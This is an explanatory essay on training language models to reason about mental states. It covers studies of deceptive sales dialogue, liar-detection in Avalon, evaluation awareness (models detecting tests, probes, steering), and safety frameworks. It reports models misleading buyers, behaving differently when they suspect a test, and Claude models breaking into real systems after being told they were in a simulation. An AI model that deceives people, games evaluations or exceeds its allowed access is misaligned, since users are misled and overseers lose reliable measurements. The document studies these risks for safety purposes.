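In one story, Aiden moves a pear to a blue crate and leaves the room. Isabella then moves it to a red treasure chest and leaves too. Outside, Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer. Under the dataset's rules, listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did, since that speaker may have seen more. Emma left before Aiden, so she now thinks the pear is in the drawer, but Isabella left after him and still thinks it is in the chest. Under the rules, speakers also assume that everyone trusts them, so Aiden thinks that Isabella thinks the pear is in the drawer.

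To answer questions about Hi-ToM's deceptive stories, a model has to work out who will believe a lie and who won't, as a liar does. So if the training affects the ability to deceive at all, these stories are more likely to have that effect than the plain Sally and Anne story.

They are less likely to make a model more inclined to deceive. In SFT, the model reads Aiden's lie but learns to produce only the target answer, which is a true statement about what someone believes. If the model infers anything about whoever wrote those answers, it should infer a person who reports accurately on other people's lies. That person is much closer to the security teacher than to the programmer who hides flaws from a customer. Developers can also leave out the sentence about everyone lying. Lu and colleagues kept only two of the assumptions in their own training prompts.

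This reassurance doesn't apply when the model is trained to write the liar's part. If the training target were Aiden's announcement, the model would learn to produce a falsehood, and nothing in the example would indicate that it was meant as a lesson. Training on conversations between characters with private goals carries some of this risk, because a lie may help a character reach its goal. For example, the highest-scoring replies that Hwang and colleagues selected could in principle have included a friend's false claim to be freezing.

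The result with the security course suggests that explaining in the prompt why a story contains a lie might be a useful precaution. This would be easy to try, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it works for belief stories, or whether belief stories cause emergent misalignment at all. The lower ethics ratings that Gong and colleagues gave their trained Llama models are consistent with mild emergent misalignment, but they have many other possible explanations.

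### Why the reward matters more

Rewarding a model for the outcome of a conversation gives it a more direct incentive to deceive than reading about liars does. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this with pairs of models in four situations. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in another, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to live more healthily.

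They measured deception by what the listener ended up believing. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{end}}\right| - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{start}}\right|\right)$$

where φ_i is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, b_i is how strongly the listener believes it, from 0 to 1, k is the number of facts and n is the number of messages from the speaker. A positive value means that the conversation moved the listener away from the truth.

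In the laptop example, the battery is failing and the screen is flawless. The buyer starts out 50% sure that the battery is healthy and 50% sure that the screen is intact, so the starting distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The seller lies about the battery, and the buyer becomes 90% sure that it is healthy, which raises the distance to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Dividing the increase of 0.4 by four messages gives an M of 0.1.

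But suppose the seller tells the same lie and also proves that the screen is intact. The distance falls to 0.9, and M becomes −0.025. The conversation now counts as informative, even though the buyer is just as wrong about the battery. A seller who discusses only the screen gets −0.125, unless the buyer takes the silence about the battery as good news. Giving more weight to the facts that matter most to the listener would improve the measure, but someone would have to work out which facts those are.

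Despite this weakness, belief misalignment matched human judgement better than four alternatives did, including a count of false statements. Its correlation with people's ratings of 60 conversations was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the alternatives.

Abdulhai and colleagues then compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions, a process that typically includes training on human ratings. Tuning raised Llama-3.1-70B's score for the house seller from 0.20 to 0.67 but lowered its score for the nutritionist from 0.52 to 0.33, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The 8-billion-parameter version's scores changed in the same directions. Training a model to be generally helpful evidently doesn't make it honest in every role, and may make it more likely to mislead when it plays a salesperson.

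They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model for the house conversations with different rewards. KTO and PPO in the table are two training algorithms.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| KTO, rewarded for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for not misleading | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, rewarded for not misleading | 0.40 | 0.11 |

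By this measure, the PPO model misled the buyer 77.6% less than the instruction-tuned version did. Its task reward was about a quarter lower, which Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider a significant sacrifice, though a company that sells houses might. However, the KTO model trained only for success did no better on the task, so the honesty reward may not have caused the drop.

This method depends on theory of mind, because a language model has to estimate what the buyer believes after each message. More accurate belief modelling would make the honesty reward more accurate, which is one of the better arguments for developing the ability. A dishonest developer could use the same estimate just as effectively to train the model to mislead people, by reversing the sign of the reward. Han and colleagues' persuasion reward partly resembled this reversed reward, because it favoured changed opinions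 regardless of whether the arguments were true.

Such a reward could produce deception even if the training left out belief stories. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes deception that targets another agent's inferences from deception learned by trial and error. The Go program AlphaGo learned ruses without an explicit model of its opponent, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned to withhold information in a similar way. A chatbot rewarded for every sale could likewise learn not to mention batteries because it sells more laptops that way, without representing what any buyer believes.

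### Using theory of mind to catch liars

Someone who can work out what another person wants them to believe is harder to fool. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this in Avalon, a game where two evil players hide among three good ones and sabotage the group's missions. One good player, the investigator, tries to identify both evil players.

The training data was 250 games, with dialogue mostly written by language models. In each round, the investigator's notes covered the evidence for and against each player, how suspicious the player seemed and what the player probably believed. For strong suspects, the notes also covered what the suspect wanted the investigator to believe. Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these notes with SFT and then RL. They also trained some versions to name the tactic behind each statement.

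In 25 new games, the best detector, a trained 8-billion-parameter model, named exactly the two evil players 18 times. Without training, the same model did so 12 times with the same kind of prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 16 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 14. With so few games, each success rate has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain. But a model this small that performs about as well as much larger ones would be cheap enough to use for monitoring an agent's conversations.

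The results were weaker on 20 games played by people. The trained detectors became better at identifying suspects from round to round, but their final verdicts didn't improve consistently. The best detector from the first test named exactly the right players in 35% of these games, up from 20% before training. Another version stayed at 40%. Lies written by language models to illustrate a chosen tactic may be easier to recognise than the lies people tell when they want to win.

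Saad and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on the verdicts alone, so some of the improvement could come from practice with Avalon rather than from reasoning about beliefs.

They argue that their notes don't teach deception because every one takes the investigator's point of view. The notes do take that point of view, but a model may still learn to deceive from them. To explain what a suspect wants the investigator to believe, a model has to reconstruct the suspect's plan, and being able to do that may make it better at devising such plans. They acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive statements in the data, but their main results don't include a test of whether the detector also became better at lying.

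One argument for optimism is that the training should help defenders more than deceivers, even if it helps both. A defender only has to recognise a pattern, while a deceiver has to keep adapting a false story to another person's reactions. If a deceiver has a 5% chance of giving the lie away in each message, a defender who recognises every slip will catch the lie within 20 messages with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

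This argument assumes that spotting deception is easier than deceiving, but nobody seems to have tested that by giving both sides the same training. Existing results are mixed. In Mittal's games, a language model that read the finished transcripts identified villagers 83.5% of the time but the Jester only 25.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing among the four roles. In a 2023 study by He et al., GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning answered 55.7% of questions correctly when the characters lied, compared with 64.0% when they didn't. The later Avalon results show that training can help.

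The argument also depends on the conversation being long. Many useful lies take one sentence, such as a seller's claim that the battery is new, and give the listener almost nothing to check for consistency. A battery report would expose this lie without any need for theory of mind, but better theory of mind may not help a listener who can't see the report.

Honest people also sometimes look suspicious. Suppose the same listener has a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest speaker in each message, and one conversation in a hundred involves a liar. After 20 messages, the listener will have suspected about 18% of the honest speakers. Only about 3% of the suspects will be liars, because honest speakers are so much more common. People could use a detector with these error rates to choose which conversations to review, but it would be a poor basis for decisions such as refusing a refund.

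## Whether it helps models recognise that they are being tested

Safety testers often deceive the model. For example, to find out whether a model will lie to a customer, they invent a customer, a shop and a faulty laptop that they want the model to treat as real. A model that gets better at working out what people want it to believe might also get better at noticing that a tester has made the situation up. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, whether or not it says so or acts on it.

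Evaluation awareness matters because a test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model lies in 10% of ordinary sales conversations but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 60% of tests. Testers will measure a lying rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. If mental-state training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, they will measure 2.8%. The training will seem to have nearly halved the lying, although the rate with real customers is still 10%.

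Models can comply with fewer harmful requests when a prompt hints that they are being tested, but also when it hints that the situation is real. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models with freely available weights 200 harmful requests, each framed in several ways. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real.

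A model that mistakes real use for a test can also do harm. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

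### Two ways to recognise a test

Suppose a model receives this prompt: "You handle sales for a used-computer shop. A customer asks whether a laptop's battery is in good condition. Your records show that the battery is failing. The shop will replace you if you miss this month's sales target. Write your reply."

On one account, the model recognises the test by inferring why someone would write such a prompt. A shop owner who just wanted an answer for a customer would have little reason to add the threat. The threat makes more sense if the writer is testing whether the model lies under pressure. The investigator in Avalon makes a similar inference about what a suspect wants others to believe. If models recognise tests this way, training them to reason about mental states could plausibly make them better at it.

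The rival explanation is that the model recognises the prompt's format and style. The prompt assigns a role, states an awkward fact, applies pressure and asks for a reply, in tidy sentences with no order number or typing mistakes. Published honesty tests often look like this. A model could learn to recognise this pattern without representing a tester, as a spam filter learns to recognise spam.

Models can also remember particular benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) treats this as a separate cue from formatting. A model that has read hundreds of versions of the Sally and Anne story can recognise the next one as a test without inferring who wrote it or why.

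Both accounts predict that a model will call the laptop prompt a test. To tell them apart, researchers need prompts whose format doesn't match their purpose. For example, the shop's manager might write a multiple-choice quiz on honest selling for new staff and ask the model to check the answers. The quiz looks like a benchmark, but the manager needs it checked. Conversely, testers might write their invented dilemma as a hurried message from a shop assistant.

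| | Looks like a benchmark | Looks like everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is testing the model | Both accounts predict "test" | Intention account predicts "test", format account "ordinary use" |
| Someone needs the work done | Intention account predicts "ordinary use", format account "test" | Both accounts predict "ordinary use" |

### How well models detect tests

Most studies of detection use a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A model gives each transcript a score for how much it looks like a test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, with ties counting as half:

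$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right)$$

Here s_i are the scores of the m tests, t_j are the scores of the n ordinary conversations, and **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose three tests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two ordinary conversations score 0.5 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

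Asking a model whether something is a test may make it more suspicious, but if the question adds 0.1 to every score, the scores keep the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, chose AUROC mainly for this reason. They acknowledge that it gives only partial protection, because the question might raise some scores more than others.

Nayan and colleagues used 500 chat transcripts to measure how well 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, detect testing. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

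Larger and newer models are better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and the scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was also that company's best detector. These scores don't show that the models beat people, because the human comparison used different transcripts. Both studies also asked the models directly, and the models may detect tests less well when they are working on a task and haven't been asked.

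### How much of this is format

Nayan and colleagues then gave 32 of the models 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose separately, as in the table above. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about the level of guessing. These two models identified more than 90% of the tests that looked like benchmarks but misclassified almost all the practical requests in the same format, evidently because they called nearly everything in that format a test.

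Models that did well on the chat transcripts had no advantage on these prompts (the rank correlation was −0.18 and not significant). If they had done well mainly by inferring a tester's purpose, they should have kept some of their advantage here.

Style also affects the strongest models' judgments. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models rate real coding sessions between users and various AI assistants by how much they resembled tests. All six gave the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest ratings. The choice of assistant accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings.

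To find out why, the researchers cut each session to the user's first message and the assistant's first reply, then compared it with a version in which the rating model wrote the reply itself. The rating model scored the sessions as more test-like with the original replies than with its own, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-5.4's replies and by 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.5's. Both versions had the same user message, so a rater that judged only the user's purpose would have rated them the same.

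However, some answers seem to involve reasoning about purpose. The researchers asked two questions about each transcript, one about its origin and one about the motive behind it. For two benchmarks of realistic work, one on software repairs and the other on professional tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" more than 89% of the time when asked about the origin but at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "test" at least 90% of the time to both questions. So a model can recognise that a task comes from a benchmark without concluding that someone's aim is to test it, though GPT-5.4 may have understood "motive" as the reason for the task itself, such as fixing a bug.

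One of the professional tasks asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 considered why someone might mention grading, reasoned that real workplaces review work too, and wrongly judged the request to be practical. Better reasoning about intentions could therefore make a model less suspicious of some tests, even if it made the model more suspicious of the threat in the laptop prompt.

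### What training adds

Within a family of models, Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Size still matters over a wide range, though. At this rate, the 64-fold difference in parameters between their smallest and largest models would add about 0.13.

Letting models reason at length before answering made no reliable difference, changing the score by less than 0.015 in each pair of Qwen3 models. This counts somewhat against the intention account, because working out why someone wrote a prompt can take several steps, and reasoning generally helps models with theory-of-mind tasks, whereas recognising a familiar format doesn't require it. But the comparison covers only one family of fairly small models.

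The gain from instruction tuning is consistent with either account. Instruction data typically includes exam-style questions, which could teach a model what tests look like, and ordinary requests, which could teach it what users usually want. Tuning also teaches models to answer questions, so tuned models may just be better at reporting what the original models could already detect.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided this last problem by measuring the models' activations, which doesn't require them to answer anything. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested that the model was talking to a real user, and the other suggested an evaluator. For each layer (one of the successive steps in which a model processes text), they averaged the difference in activations:

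$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

Here a(x) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt x. The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. A probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along v. In all six models tested, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer distinguished questions in the honesty benchmark MASK from real chatbot conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

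The researchers also followed two models through training, using copies that the developers of Olmo 3 had published from each stage. The probe worked on the base models, before any instruction tuning. Its performance improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The models also expressed awareness of being tested more often as training progressed. The table gives the share of replies to MASK questions in which GPT-5.4, acting as judge, detected at least a weak sign of this awareness.

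| After this stage | Olmo 3 7B (%) | Olmo 3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Preference training | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning training | 3.2 | 6.1 |

This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning matters, and mental-state training often takes that form. But the study compares stages of training, not kinds of data. The fine-tuning stage covered many subjects, and nobody tested whether the gain disappeared without the examples about people's beliefs and intentions.

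Developers' own reports have the same limitation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the rate of voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on the alignment of one of Anthropic's 2026 models because the model voiced such awareness so often.

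### What models represent, say and do

If a model rarely says that it is being tested, that isn't reassuring by itself. In all six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, at least 93.9% of replies showed no sign of awareness, even though the models' activations distinguished tests from ordinary use. The probe's score for a prompt also only weakly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and for most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well.

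The direction can still influence what a model says. When the researchers pushed activations toward the evaluator side, the judge's average rating of voiced awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–3 scale in three of the four models they tried. The fourth responded irregularly and often produced empty replies.

Nayan and colleagues also found that pushing Llama 3.1 8B toward "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests, and pushing it toward "deployment" made it comply with fewer, a change of about 7.5 percentage points. We would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

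Models may also have information about tests that they fail to use. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of test questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at recognising them fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on its activations for the original wording still scored at least 0.98. Similarly, the models in the Mary example correctly inferred that she couldn't see the mould but still predicted that she would report it. Training a model to act on its inferences about people might also lead it to act on its inferences about tests, even if those inferences become no more accurate.

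Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used probes on 11 models from three families to find the layer where information about whether the model is being tested is easiest to read. In two of the families, that layer was near the end of the smaller models and much earlier in the larger ones.

| Model | Best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked (%) |
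|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 | 50.7 |

Detection did not improve steadily with model size, and in Gemma 2 it got worse. Manek cautiously suggests that small models pick up local, surface cues while larger ones represent the context as a whole. The title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* describes a similar shift. If Manek is right, the intention account could become more accurate as models grow.

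The depth results could also have a simpler explanation. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model has 64 layers, so its best layer was the second. By then a model has had little chance to combine words into an idea of what someone wants, so the signal could reflect only which words the prompt contains. As Manek notes, a probe shows where information is easy to read, not whether the model uses it.

It is hard to predict how training models to reason about mental states would affect their evaluation awareness. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests in chat transcripts changed their answers less when a harmful request was framed differently. A model could therefore improve on one measure after training and stay the same or get worse on the others.

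### Theory-of-mind scores and test detection

If recognising tests depends on theory of mind, models that are better at one should usually be better at the other. No published study seems to have set out to test this, but *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) scored the same 18 models on both. Its theory-of-mind part has 156 questions, about a third of them from Hi-ToM. Its test-recognition part has 1,200 questions about whether a text comes from training, testing or ordinary use. The benchmark covers 15 abilities in total, and the correlations between pairs range from −0.70 to 0.91, so two abilities that sound related may not be correlated.

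The published averages for broader groups of abilities allow a rough comparison between theory of mind and test recognition. The "social awareness" average combines theory of mind with understanding implied meanings, cultural norms and social cues. The "situational awareness" average combines recognising tests with causal reasoning, planning and noticing misuse. Across the 18 models, the two averages correlate at about 0.61 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.20 to 0.84).

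This only weakly supports the link, because each average includes three other abilities and more capable models tend to do better at most things. There are also clear exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had an above-average social score of 56.4 but the second-lowest situational score, 40.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a low social score of 44.7 but an above-average situational score of 61.4.

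Even an experiment that trained a model on belief stories and then measured how well it detected tests could mislead. The stories are test questions, with tidy prose, a fixed set of containers and one correct answer. A model trained on thousands of them might become better at recognising that format while learning nothing about testers' intentions. It might also become worse at detecting tests, if the training led it to treat such questions as ordinary work. A matched control would have to train on questions that look just as much like a test but ask where the marble is rather than where Sally thinks it is.

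## How a developer could measure the trade-off and decide

Most experiments on mental-state training lack a matched control, so they can't isolate the effect of the mental-state content. A developer could run an experiment with this control on a small open model, and the result would settle much of the dispute between supporters, cautious developers and sceptics.

### One model and four trained copies

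The developer trains four copies of one model. Two are trained on questions about what people in a set of stories believe, want and intend, one with SFT and the other with RL. The other two are controls, trained with the same two methods on questions about physical facts in the same stories. Each method needs its own control because SFT and RL change a model in different ways.

The control questions should resemble the mental-state questions as closely as possible. In the original Sally and Anne story, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" could become "Where was the marble when Sally left?", which has the same answer, "the basket". If both copies then improve equally on new belief questions, the training has taught them to keep track of events and nothing specific to minds. The two sets of questions should also be equally hard for the original model, because RL teaches a model nothing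 from questions it always gets right.

Questions about wants and intentions have no such close physical counterpart, but the developer should include them anyway. These questions are closer to what an assistant needs to know about its users, and Zhong and colleagues found them much harder to answer with shortcuts than questions that only require tracking who saw what.

### What to test

The original model and all four copies take the same tests:

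- **User intent:** fixing deliberately vague software issues, and explaining mistakes like the one with `sorted` to real users.
- **General abilities:** mathematics, programming and refusals of dangerous requests.
- **Persuasion:** changing people's minds with true statements.
- **Deception:** selling the laptop with the failing battery, once with instructions to hide the fault and once without.
- **Test detection:** recognising tests among prompts whose format doesn't match their purpose.

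Some of these tests need live conversations because a model that shows theory of mind when reading about characters may not show it when dealing with a person, as Aoshima and Akiyama point out.

To measure persuasion, the developer could copy the procedure used by Akbulut and colleagues, as described by Google DeepMind (2026). The researchers measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned each person to a chatbot or to a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes again. They also gave participants a chance to act on their views.

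The test conversations should be long, because short ones could miss much of the benefit of modelling the listener. When Han and colleagues extended their debates from three turns each to ten, the model trained with plain RL stopped making progress, while the model with information about its opponent continued to improve. By the tenth turn, the informed model had shifted the opponent's agreement by 10.64 points more.

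Deception is the hardest to measure, because a model can give a false answer without trying to mislead anyone. As in Shkolnikov's test with the manager Amy, the developer should include some people who already know the truth, here buyers who have seen the battery report. If the model gives these buyers false answers as often as it does the others, it is probably not basing its answers on what the buyer believes.

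In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn that a model told to act as a dishonest character may only be playing a role. Role-playing matters little when measuring capability, since a fraudster would give the model the same instructions, but it would invalidate a measurement of propensity. The propensity test should therefore give the model an ordinary sales job, tell it the true state of the battery, and let it decide what to say. In the capability test, the developer should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to lie can look like one that lies badly.

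### Subtracting the control's change

The effect of the mental-state content is the change in the mental-state copy minus the change in its control:

$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here M is the score of the mental-state copy and C is the score of the control. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. The table shows how it might turn out for the two SFT copies. **All the numbers are invented.**

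| Test | Original model (%) | Mental-state copy (%) | Control (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues solved | 50 | 57 | 51 | +6 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 90 | 78 | 79 | −1 |
| People persuaded | 50 | 58 | 53 | +5 |
| Buyers misled, with instructions to hide the fault | 40 | 47 | 42 | +5 |
| Conversations with a lie, without such instructions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tests recognised | 60 | 68 | 67 | +1 |

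For persuasion, the effect is (58 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 5 points. The mathematics score fell by 12 points, but the control's fell by 11, so nearly all of the drop came from the fine-tuning method. The developer should try changing that method before blaming the stories. In this invented case, the mental-state content made the model more helpful and also better at misleading buyers on request, but no more likely to lie unprompted.

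Both copies come from the same original model, so its score cancels out and the effect on persuasion is 58 − 53. The developer still needs the original score to tell whether the mental-state copy improved or the control got worse.

### How many people and training runs it takes

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points when about half of all attempts succeed. With the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

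$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(z_1 + z_2)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 7.85}{0.05^2} = 1{,}570$$

attempts. Here p is the success rate, d is the difference to detect, and z₁ and z₂ are the standard values for the significance level (1.96) and the 80% chance (0.84). Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

If each person talks to only one copy, comparing one mental-state copy with its control takes 3,140 people, and testing both training methods takes 6,280. Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than 10,000, so a large company could recruit enough people. Tests that use software issues and mathematics problems need fewer items, because every copy can attempt the same ones. If two copies got different results on 20% of the items, about 620 items would be enough.

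Finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the training is safe. With 1,570 people per copy, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so even if the measured effect is zero, the training could still have increased successful deception by 3 points. The developer should decide beforehand how large an increase is acceptable and proceed only if the upper end of the margin is below that limit.

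Chance differences between training runs may be a bigger problem. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times, its scores had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. If the results of mental-state training varied as much, the difference between the copies would have a standard error of about 3.6 points with three runs of each, however many people took part. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 12 runs of each copy. The developer can use cheap automatic tests to measure how much the runs vary before paying thousands of participants.

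### When the added risk is marginal

The marginal risk of the training is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. A 5-point increase in a model's ability to mislead buyers won't necessarily cause more fraud.

The risk added by theory-of-mind training depends partly on what the original model can already do. In the large trials, leading models were more persuasive than expert debaters without any reported training on belief stories, so such training may add little to their persuasiveness. A small model has more room to improve, but a fraudster has less reason to use it if a stronger one is available.

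The fraudster's best alternative therefore matters as much as the model itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that training raises the success rate of a model's scam messages from 4% to 5%, and that the fraudster can already use another model that succeeds 6% of the time. The training then adds no victims. But if the stronger model's provider blocks scammers, and their next best option succeeds only 2% of the time, releasing the trained model for anyone to download would add 300 victims for every 10,000 messages. Releasing the model without the training would have added 200, so the training accounts for the other 100.

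The same ability might also come from general training. To find out, the developer could train another copy for the same time on ordinary conversations. If that copy became just as good at misleading buyers, leaving out the belief stories would offer no protection.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, uses two baselines. It defines dangerous levels of misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached such a level, it also considers other public models. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it regards the risk added by the release as probably low. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company follows it, each can add a little to what the others offer and judge its own contribution negligible while the total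 risk grows.

### Keeping the gain and limiting the harm

The developer's best-supported option is to choose the training objective carefully. Han and colleagues' models gained little from information about an opponent's beliefs until RL rewarded them for changing the opponent's mind. A developer can instead reward a model when a user's problem stays solved or, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, penalise it for leaving the user with false beliefs. The choice of objective mostly affects what the model tends to do, and someone who downloads the model can retrain it with a worse reward.

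Nguyen's survey reports no tests of unlearning or activation adjustments as ways to make theory of mind safer. It does describe experiments in which researchers read characters' beliefs from a model's activations, then adjusted those activations to change its answers to false-belief questions. Developers can therefore find and alter a model's representations of beliefs, but to prevent only harmful uses, they would also need to distinguish beliefs the model uses to help someone from those it uses to deceive them.

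Research into how models track beliefs suggests that this will be difficult. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave models stories such as one in which Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. They found that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind and stores these marks together. When asked what Carla thinks is in her container, the model uses the marks to look back to the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

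Researchers tested this explanation by copying activations into the original story from a second one, in which Carla came first and had tea. Copying from the middle layers of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to "beer", which was correct in neither story. The copied activations evidently carried the instruction "look up the first drink", which the model then applied to the original story. Copying from later layers, after the model had retrieved the word, changed the answer to "tea".

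Prakash and colleagues think that this kind of lookup is important for reasoning about text in general, so disabling it might damage much more than the model's ability to deceive. The lookup also gives the same answer whether the model is about to correct Carla or trick her. Any difference between the two uses is more likely to appear at a later step, where the model uses the belief to produce a response.

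A developer could test this by adjusting activations at that later step while the model sells the laptop and while it explains the `sorted` bug. If the model misled fewer buyers but explained the bug just as well, the two uses would be at least partly separable. The developer should then fine-tune the adjusted model on a few dishonest sales to see how easily the deception returns.

Developers who can't separate helpful from harmful uses inside the model can keep belief modelling in a separate agent, as Zhou and colleagues did, and monitor products built on it for abuse. Neither measure works once the weights are public.

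### How companies and laws treat manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google then requires a written safety case and an internal review before it releases the model to the public. The threshold, which Google calls exploratory, is still in version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was the newest version in late September 2026.

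This process could easily miss the effects of mental-state training. Google has added lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. It repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has improved in ways that could undermine the earlier case for release. It looks for such improvements using indicators like the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Training that made a model more persuasive but left its mathematics score unchanged might not affect these indicators. Google may also run shorter versions of its danger tests, which would be more likely to detect the increase in persuasiveness.

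Version 3.1 does have a lower level for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight, which is relevant if training on mental states makes models better at detecting tests. In frontierrisk's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the level's definition "notably vague" and criticises the limited role of outsiders.

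OpenAI has moved in the other direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its highest threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three other categories. Experts quoted in Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), disagreed about the change. One called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Another thought that terms of service could handle the problem, and that persuasion is hard to test before release.

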